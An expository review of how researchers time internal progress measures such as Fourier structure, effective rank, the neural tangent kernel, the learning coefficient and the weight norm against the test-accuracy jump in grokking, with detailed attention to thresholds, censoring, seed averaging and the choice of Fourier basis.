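# What moves before and after the test-accuracy jump in grokking

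## Grokking and the quantities measured inside the network

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on but does little better than chance on new examples for a long time. Then, with no change to the training procedure, it starts to get the new ones right. On a plot of the run, test accuracy seems to jump. The weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, keep changing while test accuracy is flat, and researchers have proposed several internal quantities that might show where these changes are leading before test accuracy does.

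Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the effect in *Grokking*, a year after a workshop version of the work (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Accuracy on the withheld entries improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. This is an extreme case, because the group left out weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, to show how late generalisation can begin.

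### A table with missing entries

Most later work uses modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after dividing by p, a fixed number that is usually prime. With p = 5, there are 25 possible pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a small example in which the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 but leaves out 2 + 4 = 1. A network can get the three training pairs right by storing their answers, but those answers don't help with 2 + 4. If it computes the sum instead, it also gets the missing pair right.

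The experimenter trains the network on a random part of the table and tests it on the rest. Both parts follow the same rule, so if the network fails on the test pairs, it isn't because they are a different kind of problem. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Random guessing gives the right answer once in p tries on average.

Much of the timing literature builds on the setup that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch (a full pass through the training data) was one step. In five runs with different random seeds, training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000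 and then rose to nearly 100%.

Kim's single-author preprint *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) gives more precise timings for a smaller run, in which the network trained on 158 of the 289 pairs for p = 17. Training accuracy reached 100% near step 400, while test accuracy passed 50% near step 7,000 and 90% near step 10,500. The jump from 50% to 90% test accuracy therefore took about 3,500 steps, nearly nine times as long as fitting the training data. These figures come from one seed and one architecture, but the pattern is typical.

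Timings of this kind need a stated threshold. The memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a threshold such as 0.99, and the grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy passes a threshold such as 0.95. The plateau is the period between them. In Kim's run, it lasts roughly 10,100 steps with a test-accuracy threshold of 0.9 and 6,600 with a threshold of 0.5.

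The length of the plateau also varies with the task and the amount of training data, and grokking occurs between the extremes of immediate generalisation and none at all. On one of their tables (composing permutations of five objects), Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50% when 25 to 30% was available for training. With plenty of data, Nanda and colleagues saw training and test loss fall together, without the delay. On some operations, Power and colleagues' networks never generalised within the step budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

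### Two solutions and the pull towards zero

A network can keep changing after it fits the training data partly because many settings of the weights fit that data equally well. Kim counted the independent directions in which the weights of the p = 17 network could move without changing its training outputs at step 2,000, in the middle of the plateau. The network has 6,528 weights, and holding every output on the training pairs fixed imposes 2,686 conditions. That leaves 3,842 directions in which small movements keep the training outputs the same. These movements can still change the outputs on unseen pairs, so test accuracy can change a great deal while training accuracy stays at 100%.

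Researchers usually describe grokking as a change from a memorising solution to a generalising one. Both fit the training data, but only the generalising solution works on new inputs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why training should end at the generalising solution. The paper compares how much weight different circuits, its term for the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into output scores, need to produce a confident answer. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every example added to the training set, so the weight it needs grows with the data, while the weight a generalising circuit needs stays the same. Above some critical dataset size, the generalising circuit needs less weight, so pressure towards small weights will favour it. The network still passes through the memorising circuit first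 because it learns that circuit faster.

If training favours the more efficient solution, a network that has already grokked should return to memorising when training continues on a dataset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction, and the network did return to memorising, with a collapse in test accuracy. That result is hard to explain without some competition between the two solutions, but it doesn't show when the generalising circuit forms. Their account requires this circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, which would be true whether it grew gradually from the start or appeared late and all at once. Their simulation of the full course of grokking can't be used to date these changes in a real network, because it starts with two ready-made lookup tables whose strengths training adjusts.

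The pressure towards small weights normally comes from weight decay. At each step, an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the training error, and the learning rate η controls the size of the change. Weight decay adds a constant pull towards zero, of strength λ. Early in training the error signal dominates. Once the error is close to zero, that signal is faint, and little opposes the pull along directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) offers some support for this picture from experiments with unusual learning rules. Several of the rules fitted the modular-addition training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. The amount of weight left in those free directions separated the failures from the successes without overlap, across nine configurations with three seeds each. The comparison was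 made at the end of training, so it is evidence about what weight decay does but not about when it does it.

AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, is a variant of Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, smaller where gradients have been large. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that if the pull towards zero is added to the training error, Adam rescales it too, and weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW applies the pull to the weights directly. The notation can be confusing because λ alone sets the shrinkage per step in the original formula, whereas the form now common, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step.

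Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both list η = 0.001 and λ = 1 as their usual setting. With these values, the original formula would wipe out the weights at every step, while the common one removes a thousandth of each weight, so a weight subject only to decay halves in about 700 steps. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) uses η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which makes the same halving take about 23,000 steps. Comparing two studies by λ alone can therefore be very misleading.

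It is not clear whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without it or some other regularisation, yet the most famous run of Power and colleagues, which lasted a million steps, had none. These findings may not conflict, because that run hardly generalised before step 100,000, and the main run of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps. Kim, whose theory rests on weight decay, lists grokking without it among the things the theory does not explain.

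Too much weight decay can prevent grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and sorts them into four outcomes: runs that never fit the data, runs that memorise and stay there, runs that grok, and runs that forget. The example of forgetting used about ten times the weight decay of the grokking example, and its training accuracy peaked at 94.8% and ended at 20.4%. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers also fail when weight decay is too weak or too strong. Even within the range that works, the plateau between memorising and generalising can disappear. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), runs modulo 97 with a weight decay of λ = 1 overfitted before generalising, but runs with λ = 2 generalised without a pronounced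 overfitting period, which leaves very little time for an internal measure to change before test accuracy does.

### Five things to measure

A progress measure is a quantity computed from the network that should show progress towards the generalising solution before test accuracy does. Five families of candidates recur in the literature, and a change before the accuracy jump would mean something different for each.

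Of the quantities measured, Fourier structure is the most specific to the task. Fourier analysis breaks a pattern into regular waves. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network places the numbers on circles and adds by rotation, using 5 of the 56 available frequencies. Measures of Fourier structure track how far the weights or outputs concentrate on a few waves. If these measures moved before the jump in test accuracy, the generalising mechanism would have been forming while test accuracy was still flat.

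Effective rank is the number of directions that a weight matrix or an internal representation uses. In the same finished network, the map from the last hidden layer to the 113 outputs could have used 113 directions but needed about ten, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. An early fall in rank would suggest that the network simplifies before it generalises. Researchers can compute effective rank without knowing the right algorithm in advance, which makes it easier to apply to other tasks but also harder to interpret.

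The neural tangent kernel measures, for each pair of inputs, how strongly a training update on one would change the output on the other. While the kernel stays fixed, the network only recombines the features it started with, which is called lazy training. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) hypothesises that lazy training produces the memorising solution. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) argues that, in modular addition, the network overfits in this regime and weak regularisation eventually takes it out. On this view, the kernel should stay nearly fixed during memorisation and change before or during the jump in test accuracy. Substantial change in the kernel during memorisation would be evidence against this view.

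The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It describes how fast the volume of weights that fit nearly as well as a given solution shrinks around it as the required fit gets closer. A lower value means a simpler solution. If the LLC fell before test accuracy rose, the network would have reached a simpler region before the jump. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the LLC to compare an early stage with fixed features and a late stage with learned ones. This compares the points where training settles, and finding when the LLC changes also requires values from the steps in between.

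Of the five quantities, the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, takes the least computation. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that overfitting solutions have norms above a critical value, and attributes the delay in generalisation to a mismatch between training and test loss in that region. A fall in the norm before the jump would fit this account. But weight decay reduces the norm whether or not the network is about to generalise, so an early fall is weaker evidence than an early change in a quantity such as Fourier structure.

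The first question is which of these quantities move before the jump in test accuracy (a lead), which move with it, and which move only after it (a lag). The second is whether that order is fixed or changes with the seed, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data.

Measures that move before the jump might one day help forecast sudden changes in the abilities of larger models. Nanda and colleagues raise this hope but concede that they have no criterion for when the change will come. Moving early is also not enough to make a measure a reliable forecast. In *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, a statistic of the attention layers peaked before every jump, but it also peaked in a baseline run that was still at chance when training stopped at 4,000 epochs. That run might have grokked later, but the peak alone could not show whether it would.

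## Choosing the dates to compare

To say that an internal measure moved before test accuracy, a researcher has to reduce each curve to a single date. These dates are the grokking time for test accuracy and the event time for the measure. The event time is the step at which the measure meets a stated rule for having moved, such as rising to half of its final value. The lead is the grokking time minus the event time, so if a measure moves at step 4,000 and the network groks at step 5,000, the measure leads by 1,000 steps. A negative lead is called a lag.

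The comparison should also include the memorisation time. A measure that moves while the network is still fitting its training data moves long before the test-accuracy jump, but not during the plateau.

### The accuracy threshold

There is no standard test-accuracy threshold for the grokking time. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) uses 0.9, and *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses 0.95. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses 0.98 and requires test accuracy to stay there for three evaluations in a row. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* uses 0.99. The first three are single-author preprints.

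The choice of accuracy threshold can decide whether a measure leads or lags the jump. Suppose a measure moved at step 8,000 in Kim's run, where test accuracy passed 0.5 near step 7,000 and 0.9 near step 10,500. The measure lags the jump by about 1,000 steps if the threshold is 0.5 and leads it by about 2,500 if the threshold is 0.9. Every lead in this run shifts by about 3,500 steps between the two thresholds. The gap between two internal measures doesn't change, because subtracting one lead from the other cancels the grokking time.

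Very high thresholds are unreliable because accuracy often levels off just short of 100%. In the main run of *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000 and was still at 99.35% at step 400,000, so with a threshold of 99.5% the run would have counted as never grokking. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) used a 99% threshold to date grokking in 29 seeds and found two separate clusters, 20 seeds between steps 2,340 and 4,760 and nine between 5,700 and 46,880. The paper attributes the split to the threshold because the weights contracted similarly in all 29 seeds.

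Even papers by the same author can date the jump differently. Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), also counts a run as grokked when it holds 0.98 accuracy for three evaluations, but it computes leads from the first step at 0.90. The later paper compares those leads with leads on two other tasks, which it computes from 0.98. Some of the difference between the tasks may come from the different thresholds.

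A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) did this when measuring the share of runs that grok at each of four weight decays. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the share at the best weight decay from 90% to 70%, but that weight decay still had the highest share.

### First crossings and held crossings

Test accuracy can pass a threshold and then fall back. In an extreme case from Xu, a small transformer trained at a high learning rate learned to predict how deeply nested each bracket in a string is. Its test accuracy first passed 0.98 at step 900 but did not hold that level for three evaluations until step 11,900. Xu also tracks the commutator defect, an internal measure of how much the result of two weight updates depends on their order, and it met its own criterion at step 900. The defect therefore has no lead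 over accuracy if we use the first crossing, and a lead of 11,000 steps if we use the held crossing, as Xu does.

Xu saw no such oscillation in modular arithmetic, but relapses happen there too. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, compared a standard transformer with a version modified to grok faster. All 50 of their two-layer runs on modular addition passed 0.95 accuracy. Accuracy later dropped back to 0.95 or below in 22 of the 25 standard runs and 7 of the 25 modified ones. At the end of training, 23 standard runs and 20 modified ones were above 0.95, so which network looks better depends on whether a study reports relapses or final accuracy.

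The same choice arises for the internal measure. Sivasankar (2026) dated a measure of Fourier structure in modular multiplication both ways in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, a preprint whose latest version withdraws several earlier claims. Requiring the measure to stay above its threshold for 500 steps reduced the mean lead from 2,850 to 1,960 steps for p = 59 and from 890 to 405 steps for p = 113.

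A stricter rule for dating the accuracy jump lengthens the measure's lead, while a stricter rule for dating the change in the measure shortens it. Xu requires accuracy, but not the commutator defect, to stay past its threshold for a period, which favours a long lead. Sivasankar applies this requirement to the measure but not to accuracy, which favours a shorter lead. A study that uses such a requirement should also state whether the date is the start or the end of that period.

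### Deciding when a measure has moved

A fixed threshold favours whichever measure starts closest to it. Suppose measure A starts at 0.30, measure B starts at 0.05, and both rise by 0.01 every 100 steps. A reaches 0.50 at step 2,000 and B at step 4,500, although they rise at the same rate. If each instead has to rise by 0.20 above its own starting level, both do so at step 2,000. Sivasankar ran into this problem when comparing several readings of the same activations, and repeated the comparison using equal rises above each reading's level in untrained networks.

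Dating measures by equal rises only works if they are on the same scale. A rise of 0.20 in a Fourier score has no counterpart in a rank that falls from 50 to 7. The alternative is to date each measure by when it completes a chosen fraction of its total change, but then the run has to continue until the measure settles, and the date still depends on the fraction chosen. Truong found that the lag of rank behind grokking varied from 0.65 to 1.46 times the grokking time, depending on how close the rank had to come to its final value.

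A lead can also appear because the two rules date different stages of a curve's rise. If two identical curves rise steadily from 0 to 1 between steps 5,000 and 15,000, dating one when it reaches 0.1 and the other when it reaches 0.95 produces a lead of 8,500 steps. Early-warning studies are prone to this because they are meant to flag a measure as soon as it begins to move, but they often date grokking near the end of the accuracy jump.

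A date at the earliest step that a rule allows is suspicious, because it may come from noise in the baseline. Golwala compares each signal with its value at step 3,000 and logs every 100 steps, so no flag can come before step 3,100. One signal, a running average of the gradient, was flagged at exactly that step in three of eight seeds, with apparent leads of about 2,000 steps. In four other seeds it lagged by more than 4,000 steps. Xu's baseline is the median of the first three measurements, which are at least 100 steps apart. In four of the bracket runs the onset came at step 200, no later than the third measurement.

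### Gaps in the record

Researchers record their curves at intervals, every 100 steps in Golwala's runs and every 200 in Hampton and colleagues' runs. An event that first shows up at step 4,000 in a 100-step log happened between steps 3,900 and 4,000. Because the lead is the difference between two such dates, it can be off by up to 100 steps in either direction. This hardly matters for a lead of 1,000 steps, but a lead of 100 could be no lead at all. If a study logs accuracy every 100 steps and a measure that takes more compute every 1,000, the measure's date can be almost 1,000 steps late, which makes its lead look too short.

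Some runs end before one of the events has happened. These censored runs still give a lower bound on the gap between the events. If a measure moved at step 8,000 and training stopped at step 50,000 without grokking, any eventual lead must exceed 42,000 steps. The same bound applies to the lag if the network grokked at step 8,000 and the measure had not moved by step 50,000.

Leaving such runs out can make a signal look more reliable than it is. Xu reports that the commutator defect led grokking in 11 of 11 runs on a task of translating short commands into sequences of actions. A twelfth run grokked without any detectable onset, so the signal came first in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. Leaving runs out also affects averages. In one of Sivasankar's control readings for p = 97, the mean lag was 1,029 steps over the 17 runs with a first crossing and 1,143 over the 7 runs with a held crossing.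 The means are similar, but the second leaves out 13 runs with no held crossing.

Hampton and colleagues deal with this by reporting two averages. Only 8 of 25 standard one-layer runs grokked within 50,000 epochs, at a mean of 37,350 epochs. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 gives a restricted mean of 45,952, which is fairer but still too low, since those runs would have needed longer. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) warns, about a similar comparison, that when no run in a group reaches the event, the restricted mean is just the length of training. If more than half of the runs reach the event, the median is safer because it doesn't depend on how late the rest would have been.

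### Steps and ratios

Many plots of grokking have a logarithmic time axis. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), for example, marks the onsets of several measures on one. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, so the gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000 looks as wide as the gap between 10,000 and 20,000. Late changes also look more abrupt. The rise from 50% to 90% in Kim's run spans only a factor of 1.5 in steps, so it fills a narrow strip of a logarithmic plot.

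Expressing the lead as a share of the grokking time has a similar effect. If a signal moved at step 1,000 in every run, its lead would be 50% in a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99% in one that groks at step 100,000, only because the second run grokked later.

### Averages over seeds

Grokking times vary from seed to seed. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained ten configurations with five seeds each. The spread in grokking time (standard deviation divided by mean) had a median of 8% and a maximum of 18%, near the edge of the region where grokking occurs. For a grokking time of 10,000 steps, 8% is 800 steps, close to the mean lead of 950 steps that Golwala reports for a measure of how well the network separates different answers.

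This spread makes averaged curves misleading, as the invented numbers below show. In each of five seeds, accuracy and a measure both go from 0 to 1 in a single step, and the measure always moves 1,000 steps after accuracy. The last row gives the steps at which the averaged accuracy reaches 0.95 and the averaged measure reaches 0.5.

| Seed | Accuracy date | Measure date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
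| 1 | 6,000 | 7,000 | −1,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 13,000 | −1,000 |
| 5 | 14,000 | 15,000 | −1,000 |
| Averaged curves | 14,000 | 11,000 | +3,000 |

Average accuracy climbs from 0.2 at step 6,000 to 1 at step 14,000, and with more seeds the separate jumps would blend into a smooth rise that no single network shows. Average accuracy passes 0.95 only when the slowest seed has jumped, whereas the averaged measure passes 0.5 when it moves in the third seed. As a result, the measure lags accuracy by 1,000 steps in every network but leads it by 3,000 in the averages. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same smoothing across model sizes instead of training steps. The mean over seeds improved gradually while the most common result jumped.

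Leads therefore have to be calculated separately for each seed. In Golwala's table, the separation measure's flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking in every one of the eight seeds. Pooling the dates would obscure this order, because the latest flag (step 4,800) came after the earliest grokking (step 4,200). Truong defines the grokking time on the median curve over seeds, which preserves the jump better than a mean does, but the median accuracy and the median rank at a given step may come from different networks.

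Researchers who need a single averaged plot can line up the runs first. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (2024) does this for simulated agents that learn to find a target, starting each agent's curve at the step where its performance first improves. For grokking, each run's grokking time would be the natural zero point.

### Accuracy and loss as clocks

Accuracy is a poor way to date changes in the network, even in a single run, because it counts only whether the network's top answer is correct. Accuracy changes only when a test pair's margin, the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one, crosses zero.

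Suppose that the margins of all test pairs start between −1.2 and −0.8 and rise by 0.1 every 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stays at zero for 8,000 steps, then climbs to its maximum of 100% over the next 4,000, even though the margins rise at a constant rate throughout. Test loss usually depends on the probability given to the correct answer, so it responds much sooner. If only one wrong answer per pair has a significant probability, the loss on a typical pair falls from 1.31 to 0.80 before any answer becomes correct.

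The workshop paper *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model in which this conversion is exact. An example counts as correct if its squared error is below a small tolerance ε, and accuracy is Erf(√(ε/2L)), where L is the loss and Erf is a standard S-shaped function. When the loss is 1,000 times ε, accuracy is 2.5%. Further tenfold falls in the loss raise it to 8%, 25%, 68% and 99.8%. A loss that shrinks by the same factor in every period therefore produces a long flat stretch in accuracy and then a jump. No formula of this kind exists for the transformers in most grokking studies. Kim's theory, for instance, predicts a smooth decline in test loss but does not supply the margin argument needed to explain the abrupt rise in accuracy.

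Any measure that grows smoothly with the margin will therefore tend to lead accuracy, even if it adds no information beyond the test loss. Comparing it with the test loss as well is a stricter check, but the loss has problems too. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that validation loss first falls, then grows, and then drops rapidly as the network groks, so researchers have to say which of these changes they are dating. The loss also depends on the network's confidence. Halving all the output scores leaves every answer the same but lowers the loss on confidently wrong answers, so an early fall in test loss need not mean that the network has begun to generalise.

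### Fitting the whole curve

Miller and colleagues avoid relying on a single crossing by fitting an S-shaped curve to the entire accuracy record:

A(t) = a · Erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here t is the training time, and a and b follow from the chance level and the highest accuracy. The fit gives t\*, the midpoint of the jump, and s, its sharpness. With training and test accuracy fitted in the same way, the relative grokking gap is the test midpoint divided by the training midpoint, minus one. If the training midpoint is at step 500 and the test midpoint is at step 5,000, the gap is 9. The relative sharpness is the test sharpness divided by the training sharpness.

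They applied the method to the linear model and to a small network trained to detect whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, with irrelevant random bits added to delay generalisation. In both cases, the jump was less sharp when the relative gap was larger, so a long plateau doesn't imply that a sharp jump will follow.

A fitted date is less sensitive to one noisy checkpoint, and a bad fit suggests that the curve has some other shape. The same procedure would work for an internal measure that rises in an S-shape, and subtracting its midpoint from that of test accuracy would compare the same point on both curves. It would not work for accuracy that repeatedly falls back, or for a rank that rises before it falls. When the network fits its training data very quickly, the relative gap is also sensitive to small shifts in the training midpoint. Moving that midpoint from step 100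 to step 200 roughly halves the gap. Midpoint dates are also earlier than most published grokking times. In modular addition, where chance accuracy is close to zero, the midpoint is near 50% accuracy.

### What a timing claim must report

- The accuracy thresholds for memorisation and grokking, and whether the order survives a lower and a higher one.
- The rule for the event time, and the level from which the measure starts.
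- Whether each date is a first crossing or a held one, and for how long it had to hold.
- The logging interval of every curve.
- The length of training and the number of runs in which either event never happened.
- The lead in each seed, in steps, alongside the grokking time of that seed.
- The date at which test loss moved, and which turn in the loss that date refers to.

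## Timing the Fourier structure

Fourier structure is the easiest of the five quantities to interpret because researchers know how a trained network uses it to add. They can therefore date the appearance of a particular mechanism rather than a general change in the weights, but the date depends on which part of the mechanism they measure and the order in which they read the numbers.

### Adding by rotation

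The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits ka/p of a full turn from the start, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. With p = 113 and k = 14, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn and 20 sits at 54/113, once we drop the whole turns. The two angles add up to 98/113, which is where 7 sits, and 7 is the remainder when 100 + 20 is divided by 113.

Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer does this with sines and cosines. Its embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of values, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products, using the identity

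cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p

and the corresponding one for sine. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, that wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two waves is near zero, while the correct answer's total is 2. An answer that is off by 16 still scores 0.994 and 0.961 on these two waves, but a third wave at k = 52 is negative there and lowers its total. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the four networks trained from other seeds used three or four each.

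To check this account, the group edited the output scores of the finished network. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping those five and removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been raising the loss. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar solution in a simpler two-layer network. Each hidden neuron becomes a cosine wave at one frequency, and the waves combine into what the paper calls a majority vote.

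### Concentration, restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built several measures on this mechanism. One measures how concentrated the embedding is on a few frequencies. They calculate the strength of each of the 56 frequencies in the embedding and summarise the values with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all the strength. Five equally strong frequencies and 51 absent ones would give 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Real networks are less concentrated than this, and five trained with p = 109 ended between 0.68 and 0.78.

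Concentration can be measured without knowing in advance which frequencies the network will use, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the strong ones. The main network's embedding had six strong frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. A network can also generalise with a low concentration score. When the group replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the networks reached at least 99.6% test accuracy with embedding scores of 0.19 to 0.26.

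The other two measures test what the waves contribute to the answers. Both start by writing the output scores as a sum of waves in a and b. For restricted loss, the group keeps the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, deletes the rest and calculates the loss again. A low restricted loss means these waves are enough to give the right answers. For excluded loss, the group deletes the key frequencies, keeps the rest and calculates the loss on the training pairs. This should barely change the loss of a memorising network, whose output uses all the frequencies, but it should greatly raise the loss of a network that adds by rotation. A rise in excluded loss therefore means the network has come to depend on rotation for training answers it already got right.

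Restricted and excluded loss can only be computed after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. For excluded loss, the group mentions a way to avoid this by deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. They report that this gives broadly similar curves.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The curves for the main run led Nanda and colleagues to divide training into three phases.

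| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Fourier concentration | Almost flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |
| Test loss | Stays high | Stays flat | Drops suddenly |

Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before test loss starts to drop. Training loss stays flat over this period, so the network is changing how it computes the training answers while fitting them equally well. But concentration rises mostly during the jump. Whether Fourier structure appears to come first therefore depends on the measure used, even for the same circuit in the same run.

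The group concludes that the circuit forms well before grokking and that the jump comes when weight decay removes the memorising solution. The restricted loss supports a weaker version of this claim. It begins to fall before the test loss does, and accuracy during training is higher when only the key frequencies are kept, so a useful circuit was present early. But the restricted loss bends at the start of the jump and keeps falling through cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the network grokked.

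These dates come from the shape of the curves, not a stated threshold, so the lead of 8,000 epochs is approximate. The four other seeds went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times in each.

A network the group trained without weight decay serves as a control. It never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, so excluded loss doesn't simply drift upwards during training, though the plot covers only one seed. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), which studies two-layer networks, describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether Fourier structure forms at all.

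Researchers still treat the Fourier circuit as a candidate progress measure, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) lists it among the proposed indicators. But the original evidence covers only a handful of seeds and doesn't give an event time for each run to compare with the grokking time.

### Counting the neurons that share a frequency

*Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (Sivasankar, 2026) proposed a measure that gives such a date without needing the final frequencies. The paper is an earlier version of the single-author preprint now called *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*. The author has withdrawn the earlier version's causal and predictive claims, but the later work starts from its definition of the measure.

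The measure is the Frequency Synchronization Degree (FSD). For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activation over all input pairs that have the same answer, which leaves one value per answer. A Fourier transform of these p values gives the neuron's strongest frequency. If m is the largest share of neurons that have the same strongest frequency, then

FSD = (m − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the share that each frequency would get if the neurons divided evenly among all of them. With p = 97 there are 48 frequencies, so c is about 0.02. The FSD is 0 for an even division and 1 when every neuron has the same strongest frequency. The earlier version counts a network as synchronised at the first checkpoint with an FSD of at least 0.80, which requires about 80% of the neurons to agree.

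This rule is hard to meet for a network that adds with several frequencies. If the neurons of a network with p = 113 were divided evenly among five frequencies, the FSD would be about 0.19, no matter how well the network added. Sivasankar defines an extension that counts several frequencies together, but the earlier version relies on the single-frequency form.

In a one-layer transformer, Sivasankar found that the FSD reached 0.80 at step 5,500, 1,000 steps after grokking. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, excluded loss moved thousands of epochs before grokking. This apparent conflict may come from the measures, since excluded loss responds to any reliance on the key frequencies, while the FSD stays low until one frequency dominates. Both results would fit a network that begins to use frequencies during the plateau and settles on fewer of them during or after the jump,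 though one run is weak evidence that it settles on fewer.

### Multiplication in the right order

A network can also multiply by rotation, but it has to arrange the numbers differently. If p is prime, the powers of a suitable number run through all the non-zero numbers modulo p. For p = 5, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. These exponents are called discrete logarithms, and multiplying two numbers adds them. Multiplying 4 by 3 adds the exponents 2 and 3 to give 5, which is equivalent to 1 because the powers repeat every four exponents. The answer is therefore 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

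A neuron that follows a smooth wave in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 will look jagged in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. For larger primes, a single clean wave in the discrete-logarithm order spreads over nearly all the frequencies in numerical order. A measure that uses numerical order can then miss a circuit that is already there, because its basis, the set of patterns used to describe a signal, doesn't suit the task.

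The earlier version of the preprint illustrates the danger. In its multiplication run with p = 97, the network grokked at step 3,000, but the FSD did not reach 0.80 until step 13,000. Sivasankar took this 10,000-step lag as evidence that the early signal was specific to addition, and suggested that a network trained on multiplication used a different algorithm, perhaps one based on discrete logarithms, with Fourier structure appearing afterwards as a side effect of weight decay.

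For the latest version, Sivasankar trained 20 networks on multiplication modulo p for each of p = 59, 97 and 113, and read the same activations in discrete-logarithm order and in two control orders. The discrete-logarithm reading came first in 59 of the 60 networks. With the 500-step holding rule, it preceded grokking by an average of 1,960 steps for p = 59, 1,237 for p = 97 and 405 for p = 113.

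For p = 97, the measured Fourier structure lagged grokking by 10,000 steps in the one earlier run but led it by a mean of 1,237 steps over the 20 newer runs. The holding rule can't explain the difference, because it shortens leads. A comparison within the newer runs is better evidence because it uses the same activations throughout. At p = 97, one control reading lagged grokking on average, and in 13 of the 20 networks it never held its threshold. Someone with only that reading would have concluded that the structure formed late or not at all.

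A late Fourier signal may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong basis, not that the structure formed late. Before accepting a lag, it is worth checking whether the measure uses the order that turns the task into addition. If nobody knows the algorithm, a late signal leaves the question open. An early signal is more informative because reading the neurons in an unsuitable order tends to hide a wave, but it has to exceed the signal from an untrained network.

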